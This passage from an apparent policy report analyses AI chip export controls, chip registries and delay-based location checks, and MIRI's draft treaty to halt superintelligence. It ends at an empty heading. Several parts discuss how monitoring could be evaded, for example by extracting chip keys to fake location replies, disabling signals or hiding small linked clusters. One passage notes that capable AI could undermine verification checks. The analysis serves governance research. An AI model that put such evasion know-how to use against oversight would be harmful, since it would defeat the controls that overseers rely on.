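Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that American controls achieve little if China can buy the same equipment elsewhere. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls this the "allied gap". The gap is clearest in servicing. Chipmaking machines need regular repairs, adjustments and software updates, which the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials cannot legally provide to restricted Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even for machines they can no longer sell there. The American companies therefore lose business while the factories still get support for their Dutch and Japanese machines.

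Sponsors also want to stop companies from evading controls that apply to particular factories. A Chinese chipmaker can buy a machine for an old plant and later move it to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains. Covering whole companies and their affiliates would make this harder.

The stockpiling of 2023 and 2024 is the best argument for a deadline, because it shows how much a buyer can gain while allies negotiate. Just Security also cites a Cold War precedent, the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end American aid to any country that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. The allies in CoCom therefore cooperated partly under pressure. Just Security proposes combining the MATCH Act with trade benefits for allies that agree to shared controls, and with the STRIDE Act, a separate bill that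 tells the State Department to negotiate those controls. Taiwan has already accepted such terms. Its trade agreement with the United States offers better access to the American market and obliges Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own law.

### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding its export policy. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the MATCH Act went "way too far" and that, if it passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it. Ten Dutch lawmakers proposed a motion asking the government to seek a public rejection from the European Commission (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Parliament then wrote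 to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

Germany has also raised objections, France has supported the Dutch, and the EU has joined the protest. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, but Congress may vote before then.

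ASML has a lot to lose in China, which provided 29.1% of its sales in 2025 and, by the company's forecast, will provide about 20% in 2026. It could also find it impossible to obey both American and Chinese law. Rules that China adopted in April 2026 let the government forbid companies operating there from complying with foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial. Just Security argues that allies could remove this conflict by adopting equivalent controls of their own, since China would then have no American order to object to. That would take away one legal ground for retaliation, but China has others. It banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, before it adopted these rules.

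The governments also disagree about the threat, whereas CoCom's members had the same adversary. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, as arguing that the MATCH Act depends on a shared view of security that does not exist. Europe's main security problem is Russia, and its governments see Washington as accommodating towards Moscow.

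The Dutch may still give way. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, recalls that the Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023, then introduced its own controls that year and has tightened them several times since. But the Dutch government chose those controls itself. It has told parliament that it will not take orders from Washington, so it would find it harder to adopt the same rules under a deadline, even if it had been willing to negotiate them.

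Some American critics want to leave the president free to bargain. Amuse on X argues that Trump already has enough power to press the allies, and that the bill would restrict the concessions he could offer in return. The same problem would arise if a future agreement offered China access to chipmaking equipment in exchange for accepting AI safety rules. A president could not grant that access while the law required officials to refuse licences, so Congress would have to amend the law or let it expire.

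### European machines and American chips

European politicians complain that Washington wants to stop ASML's sales while allowing Nvidia's. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," said Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician quoted by Freedom Bunker. Licensing records support this complaint. In the months after the MATCH Act's introduction, American companies held approvals to sell nearly 880,000 chips to China while Congress debated cutting off Dutch equipment.

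One security argument for controlling lithography machines more strictly than chips is that a machine can help produce chips for many years, and its users learn from it how to make more. But an AI developer can use an imported chip at once, while a machine yields chips only after a factory has installed it and started production. The AI Overwatch Act would bring the two policies closer by barring the best American chips too. It would not close the gap entirely, because the bill targets Blackwell-class chips and Nvidia still earns billions from weaker ones.

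In any future agreement, allies will be slow to accept losses that the leading state avoids. Under the Montreal Protocol, the largest producers of CFCs cut first. American chip companies have already lost much of their Chinese market, but Washington can reverse the decisions that caused those losses, as it did for the H200.

### Evidence on whether the controls work

The strongest evidence for the controls is China's low chip output. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, so China cannot yet replace foreign chips. The controls probably explain part of this gap, since BIS has also restricted high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's main shortage. They do not explain all of it, because Chinese factories were already behind before 2022.

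Critics point to how fast the output is growing. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), an opinion article against adding the chip bills to the defence bill, cites shipments of 572,000 Huawei AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. At that pace Huawei would ship 1.14 million in the year, somewhat less than the 1.5 million Epoch AI projects, but the two figures are consistent if production is still rising. Chip counts can also mislead, because by number Huawei's projected output is about a quarter of Nvidia's.

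Epoch AI's comparison of data centres in November 2026 supports the same conclusion. Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the American site Colossus 2, which would therefore have about 1.2 million. China has plenty of electricity for such projects, so chips are more likely to be the limit. But the comparison covers only one site in each country, and a Chinese developer can train its models outside China.

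The Institute for Progress estimate of the computing power Chinese companies rent from foreign data centres, 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, is larger than Huawei's estimated chip output for the year. If both estimates are roughly right, the November rule could limit Chinese companies' access to computing power more than a further restriction on shipments would. To provide the same amount without a licence, operators would have to divide it among at least 1,300 unlinked sites, each just below the threshold. This would make large training runs impractical, though smaller clusters could still run finished models for customers. No compliance data is available yet because the rule is so new.

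Smuggling is harder to measure because the people who know the quantities hide them. The best-known recent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but that is the value of the deals, not of any chips that reached China illegally. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026. Since the department took this long to act on one of Nvidia's major customers, it has probably missed smaller cases.

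ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that further restrictions would make Chinese companies develop competing machines faster. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues in *GT Voice* that years of controls have failed to stop China's chip and AI industries from advancing. Both have an interest in the outcome, but China did begin producing its own advanced DUV machines in July 2026. The controls gave Chinese factories a reason to buy local equipment that they might otherwise have rejected as inferior, but Beijing was already trying to build a domestic chip industry with Project 909 in the 1990s, long before the controls.

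The MATCH Act would make it more important to know how close Chinese suppliers are to matching ASML's immersion DUV machines. The original bill generally covers equipment only if China cannot make a comparable product in high volume, but it names immersion DUV machines regardless. If Chinese suppliers are close to matching them, ASML would lose customers and the ban would do little to delay China. If they are still several years away, cutting off both new machines and servicing could hold back Chinese chip production well into the five years that the law would last. China's first production machines do not settle this, because a factory needs them to run reliably for months at a time, and outsiders have little data on whether they can.

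## Proposals to make chip access depend on safety compliance

American chip controls depend mainly on who the buyer is and where its parent company is headquartered. Two proposals would make chip access depend on how well the buyer's country regulates AI. A 2023 proposal would certify countries and restrict trade with those without certification. Belfield's proposal, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, would combine an inspection agency with an agreement among the countries that supply chips. Congress and Nvidia have since taken up some of the tracking methods in that proposal, but no American rule in force requires a buyer to develop AI safely.

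### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would judge governments rather than companies. It would write minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them.

The plan is modeled on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments and publishes the results but does not penalize them. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the US if the country falls short of the organization's standards, and China and the EU have related policies. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also audits governments. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012,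 though they add that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess.

To earn a certificate, a country might have to license AI companies, large data centres and any model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers. The two thresholds are roughly consistent, since 1,000 H100s each running at 400 trillion operations a second would perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. But 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the threshold that had become common by 2024. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the training threshold as algorithms improved.

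Members would enforce the standards by refusing to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. The organization might require each country to write both bans into its own law before certifying it. Governments would usually rather leave it to others to punish a violator, but under this requirement, a government that didn't enforce the bans would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement would make the system harder to launch, and that if one of the largest markets left, other members might drop their bans too.

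The import ban would be difficult to enforce. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Even with physical goods, a customs officer cannot tell from a car which AI model helped to design it. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol left a similar question open for goods made with CFCs. Trager and colleagues think World Trade Organization rules would probably allow both AI bans, because members may restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security. A country that challenged a ban could still argue that a less restrictive measure was available.

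National regulators would inspect the AI companies. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement to protect technical secrets, since anyone who examines an advanced model closely may learn how its developer trained it. Smaller countries could ask the organization to inspect companies for them. The drawback is that the American and Chinese governments would each vouch for their own companies. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that a lift might inspire less confidence if it carried a sign that the owner of the house had inspected it. The organization would also not oversee AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could exempt a project by taking it over.

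### An inspection agency and a suppliers' agreement

Belfield proposes dividing the work between two institutions, as governments did with nuclear energy. An International AI Agency, like the IAEA, would set safeguards, check that members follow them and help members get access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The safeguards could include risk assessments before large training runs, tests of finished models and protection of model files against theft. Unlike the treaty proposals that would limit training itself, the agency would not try to stop advanced AI.

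The agency would grow out of existing cooperation. National AI safety institutes would test new models and share their methods, and governments would turn the best methods into common safeguards at international AI summits. Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and inspectors would visit data centres only later. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

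### From a chip registry to conditional access

The Secure Chips Agreement would develop in four phases, and only the last would tie chips to safety. In the first, every advanced AI chip would get a unique identity number, and makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a registry, from manufacture to disposal. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These reports would cover most of the chips but miss some of the most likely leaks, because the list leaves out AMD, which also designs AI chips, and smaller cloud companies such as Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the best-known recent smuggling case.

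The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is held accountable, so each company has a reason to check the next company. Auditors would also pick chips at random from the registry and visit to check that they are where they should be.

The auditors would need few checks. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance that 300 checks all do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors would therefore have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing, almost regardless of the size of the registry. The table applies the same calculation to 5.9 million chips, Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output for 2026.

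| Share of chips missing | Number missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 29,500 | 78% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 5,900 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 590 | 3% | 30,000 |

Checking 300 chips would probably expose large-scale smuggling but could miss a more careful operation. More than one in five such audits would miss a loss of 29,500 chips, and that many H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. The auditors also have to choose the chips themselves and find each one, possibly in 300 different buildings. If they saved time by checking many chips at a few sites, they could miss a warehouse that a smuggler had emptied.

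The third phase changes the chips themselves. A secure enclave, a protected part of the chip, would make it harder to steal a model. Slower links between chips would stop a buyer from joining thousands of them into a training cluster. American officials relied on slow links in their first chip rule but dropped this approach a year later. With remote enforcement, a chip would slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed permit. Under multiparty control, a large training run could begin only after several parties had approved it, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. Importers would probably resist permits and vetoes the most, because foreign governments could use them to shut down computers the importers had paid for.

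Belfield considers delay-based location checks the best developed way to verify where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. GPS is unsuitable, as the Greek news site Liberal.gr explained in 2025, because people can fake its signals and the real ones often do not get through data-centre walls.

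A chip diverted from Europe to China would respond tens of milliseconds late, not "a few microseconds" late as Belfield writes. A signal covers only 200 metres of fibre in a microsecond, so an extra 8,000 km would add about 80 milliseconds to the round trip, which is much easier to measure. Moves over short distances are harder to detect. Part of the Chinese coast is within 500 km of Taipei, so a server in Taipei would need a reply much faster than one consistent with that distance to show that a chip was still in Taiwan.

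A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean that congestion delayed the signal. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could send the signals through other computers, but this would only add to the delay and make the chip look further away. However, a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from a computer near the server, so the method depends on how well that key is protected. Hoefer is right that an owner could also disable the signal. Someone would then have to find out whether a chip that did not reply was stolen, broken or switched off.

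In the final phase, members would withhold large quantities of advanced chips from states that stayed out of the agency or failed its checks. A state that returned to compliance could regain access.

### Location checks in law and in products

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members introduced a House version six days later. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. Besides location checks, it would require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill now depends on the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass the defence bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the Chip Security Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, according to VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

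The bill allows several ways to track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies and signals from the chips. Eastland reports that the version for the defence bill calls for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because a timed signal can show that an owner is lying, whereas a company's statement depends on the owner's honesty.

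The claim that tracking is infeasible, which Nvidia's trade group made in March 2026, has become harder to defend. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had said privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's products support Foster's account.

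In 2025 Nvidia introduced optional software that could locate its chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). The current version, Fleet Intelligence, uses data from servers and the delay in their signals to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also runs a daily cryptographic check that each chip is genuine and has not been tampered with. Nvidia offers this check only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not for the H100 or H200.

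Nvidia's 30 November 2026 requirement to install the software applies to cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

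These measures resemble the registry and location checks in Belfield's plan, but Nvidia runs the software and the US Commerce Department audits the results. An international registry would also need reports from other chip designers. Other governments would have to trust the data, and many would want their own inspectors to confirm it.

Knowing where a chip is also doesn't identify who is using it. Hoefer gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might serve an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power addresses this by requiring suppliers to identify their customers. An agency that wanted to enforce safety rules would need to know where chips are and who is using them, and would still have to find out what those customers were training.

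Informers may prove as useful as new hardware in catching chip smugglers. CoCom learned of the Toshiba Machine sale from an informer. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected when their information leads to successful action against chip smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House has yet to vote on it.

### What states would gain

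The Secure Chips Agreement needs only the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain to join. Belfield expects them to do so because they share American concerns about China and value the alliance, and later because they would also want to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with weak rules. The dispute over the MATCH Act makes that expectation look optimistic. A joint agency could answer the Dutch complaint that Washington is deciding Dutch export policy, but it would not make up for ASML's lost sales.

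Importing countries would join to keep buying chips. A country that already buys them freely would have to meet a new condition to keep that access, so the agreement would work mainly as a threat. Malaysia and Singapore, whose buyers have generally needed American licences since November 2026, would have more to gain from joining if compliance brought them easier terms.

American officials have already considered making chip access conditional. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, drawing on Reuters, describes a draft rule from March 2026 for orders of 200,000 chips or more. Buyers would have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees, and let export control officers visit their sites. None of the reported conditions concerned AI safety, but a government willing to require site visits could add safety checks to them.

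Neither proposal has a reliable way to discipline the United States. American companies design most AI chips, and the other suppliers could cut them off only by refusing to make the chips or supply the equipment for making them. Belfield, discussing a separate idea, observes that East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China, so Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to refuse. The import ban is more promising. If Europe and Japan closed their markets to AI from an uncertified United States, American companies would lose sales that they could not replace at home. The ban would also affect a country that made all its own chips and no longer needed foreign ones. However, Washington would probably retaliate, and its allies might give way first.

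China could gain the most in principle, because it faces the tightest restrictions. But Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, since today's controls also depend on other considerations. China could adopt every required safety rule and still not get the chips. It would be able to sell its AI products in members' markets, and that access may be worth more to Beijing as China's own chip industry grows.

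### Objections and Belfield's replies

Any restriction on chips encourages smuggling. Belfield replies that existing controls already do so and that most assessments found the amount small. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough for 10% of the country's AI training capacity, though higher estimates put the share at 40%. Belfield is right that the problem exists with or without a new agreement, but it would matter more under one, because rules meant to prevent any dangerous training run can fail if a single developer collects enough chips, whereas controls meant to slow a rival can succeed despite some smuggling.

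The agreement would also give excluded states a reason to make their own chips. In 2024 Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from doing without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output support "years", but "decades" looks less likely now that China produces its own DUV machines. Conditional access might reduce the incentive slightly, since a compliant state could buy what it needs. But a government that could lose its supply over a disputed safety finding would want its own factories even while it complied.

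Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Belfield accepts that a chip agreement would invite a similar complaint, and expects large buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent it. The reply is that US export controls already affect the whole world and have bipartisan support, so without an agreement Washington would draw the division alone. A chip agreement would also be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because any state could in principle qualify by meeting the safeguards, whereas the list of nuclear-weapon states is closed. This advantage would disappear if suppliers exempted themselves from the safeguards or judged their allies more leniently.

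The most serious objection is that the agreement would probably exclude China. Belfield answers that the agreement would be less hostile than the present controls because China could get better access to chips if inspectors could verify its assurances. But Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at the chip controls and fear of espionage. Only states in the agency could buy chips in large quantities, so China would have no way to qualify for better access. The US government has also weakened its bargaining position by approving H200 sales to China without asking for safety rules in return.

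China has shown no interest in controls that the United States designs alone. It condemned Congress's move to put the Chip Security Act and two related measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A credible offer would have to specify which chips China could buy and give it a part in judging compliance. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for the leading AI states, presumably including China, but do not promise it chips. Belfield's agreement offers chips in return for compliance, but would probably leave China out of the agency that judges compliance.

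## A proposed treaty to stop the development of superintelligence

Unlike Belfield's chip agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with the United States and China and invites other countries to join. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft in November 2025. It would ban large training runs, put most AI chips under inspection and outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. The drafters think superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They want a halt that could last for decades, until alignment researchers have a record of success. The draft's fifteen articles set rules and control chips, but none creates a fund for safety research.

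### A council of two

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only members at first, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and update the technical limits. Its Director-General could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, whereas an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes a year. The Director-General's change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

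Other members would have much less say than members do under the Montreal Protocol. They could recommend amendments but not vote on them, and an amendment would take effect for everyone once the United States and China agreed. The council would start small so that it could act quickly, and it could later admit other states with influence over AI. Only council members would pay into the regular budget, so at first those two governments would fund the whole body.

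The agreement would need Taiwan's chipmakers, but Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Limits on training

The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the usual 10²⁶ threshold for extra scrutiny. It would also ban post-training (further training of a finished model) that uses more than 10²³ operations, because anyone can already download many powerful models and try to improve them.

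Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The developer would have to show its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during training and pause the run. Smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits are well below the amount of computation already used to train AI models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would have stopped both. People could keep using existing models.

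The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and a dangerous model may be impossible to contain afterwards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that nobody knows how many operations (FLOP) superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. This supports a low limit, but negotiators would have little evidence for choosing 10²⁴ FLOP over 10²³ or 10²⁵.

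### Finding and gathering the chips

Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s have a total processing performance, the measure used in American export law, of about 253,000. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power starts at 12 million, about 47 times as high.

Each member would have 120 days to find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and register every chip. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors added. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to an inspected site and use them remotely. They would still own the chips, and if the US government seized them outright, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory,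 much as in Belfield's registry.

The agreement allows up to 16 H100s without a declaration, few enough to make a banned training run very slow. Each chip can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 50% of that speed, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips would perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days and the banned 10²⁴ in two years. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, the banned run would take almost five years.

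An evader could try to link several small clusters over the internet. Ten sites with 16 chips each could in theory finish the two-year run in 73 days. Chips networked to work together count as one cluster under the draft, which also bans research on training across scattered sites, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

The drafters would look for the largest clusters first. The table shows their schedule and how long each cluster would need at the speed above.

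| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors monitor all larger clusters by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

At the cluster sizes shown, the deadlines come just before a cluster could finish a banned run, but this is not true at other sizes. A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish in about 31 hours, and inspectors might not reach it until day 10. A cluster of 90 chips would need about 130 days, and inspectors might not find it until the second year. The schedule also conflicts with the draft's deadline of 120 days for every cluster above the limit.

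Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips from their size, heat and electricity use. The drafters are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. MIRI admits that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. The agreement is therefore most vulnerable to clusters of roughly 100 to 1,000 chips, which may be small enough to hide but could complete a banned training run in twelve days to four months. Many chips may already be missing, since the drafters estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

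The proposed treaty would combine many imperfect methods to detect secret projects. Investigators would compare sales records with declarations, interview the technicians who build data centres, watch the black market and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They might also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre. These methods should work better against a large secret project, which needs many people, than against a few researchers with a room full of chips.

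### Why members' own chips come under control

Export controls alone would not restrain the countries most likely to build superintelligence, because those countries would be members of the treaty. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The American and Chinese governments would also suspect each other of hiding chips. Inspecting only new chips would not resolve this suspicion, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

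Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales to outsiders would be denied by default. Outsiders would also need authorisation to buy ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which include those in most modern phones and computers. These restrictions would penalise staying out much more harshly than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

Chipmaking machines would face stricter rules than chips because a country that left the treaty could keep using them to make chips for years. Both council members, the United States and China, would have to consent to every transfer, even one between two other members. The Dutch company ASML, for example, would need approval from both Washington and Beijing to send a machine to a factory in South Korea. The Dutch government already objects to the United States deciding its export policy.

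### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model. One method is to allow only slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slow cables make training impractical but still allow inference. Operators would also declare what their chips compute, and the technical body would have some of that work repeated to check that the results match.

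Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would supplement these checks. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, so continuous monitoring has a precedent, but inspectors cannot tell from cameras alone which calculation a processor is performing. If they could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off. The technical body could also require chips to have devices that let the council switch the chips off remotely.

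The drafters estimate that secure monitoring devices on the chips are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need constant physical access. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Governments would probably insist on this, though a secret project would be most likely to hide in those data centres.

Verification becomes harder if finished models can do AI research. In August 2025 the drafters did not think that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Running an approved model could then violate the research ban, and slow cables would not prevent it. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International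 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), warns that checks able to withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult to build.

### Banned research and permitted safety work

The agreement has to restrict research as well, or better algorithms would gradually undo the cap on computing power. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations required for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, cut the number to about a seventh.

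The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Members would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

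Enforcement would focus on people. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including sting operations and AI systems that review a company's code without revealing it to human inspectors.

Small experiments would escape most of these methods. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the agreement's declaration limit, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so testing them properly takes more chips. Scher relies heavily on deterrence, guessing that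 criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This estimate is speculative and covers only human effort, which matters less if copies of an AI system can do the research.

A research ban might also violate American protections for free speech. Under a 1946 law, some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb.

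Much alignment research could continue. Researchers could study how existing models work internally, test them for dangerous behaviour and train small ones freely. The technical body could also approve safety evaluations that needed more than 10²⁴ operations. Research on new training methods would be harder, even for methods meant to make AI safer. Researchers could not use a new method above 10²² operations until the technical body added it to the approved list, and the body might refuse if the method also made models more capable. Researchers would also have few chances to study problems that appear only in systems more advanced than today's.

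The technical body would lead research on verification, but the draft covers funding for alignment research only in its suggestions for how governments might cooperate. This omission is odd because the halt would end only when alignment research succeeds.

### Violators, outsiders and members that leave

A member that suspected another of cheating would ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could also request an inspection. If the council approved, the suspected member would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council could respond to a violation by demanding extra monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions.

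This procedure would work poorly against China and the United States, the two states that matter most. The council needs consensus to inspect or condemn, and the draft does not remove an accused member's veto, so either state could block an inspection on its own territory. The agreement instead lets each of them investigate with its own intelligence services and receive all the technical body's information.

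The treaty also lets any member act alone. If there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the site. The member must explain its aims publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat ends. The council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise in advance not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

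The draft treaty explicitly lets great powers respond to a violation as they like, which Zaidi and Dafoe assumed they would do under the Baruch Plan. The threat of force might deter a small state, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, whatever either had promised.

States that stay out would face trade restrictions, sanctions and the same threat of force, even though they had not agreed to the treaty. The drafters cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, so a government would have to read it very broadly to justify bombing a foreign data centre to stop a training run. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, and would gain the right to own large clusters if they joined.

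The draft deals with withdrawal more thoroughly than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which North Korea kept its plutonium when it left. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse to do this, but its refusal would give the other members up to a year's warning.

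### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

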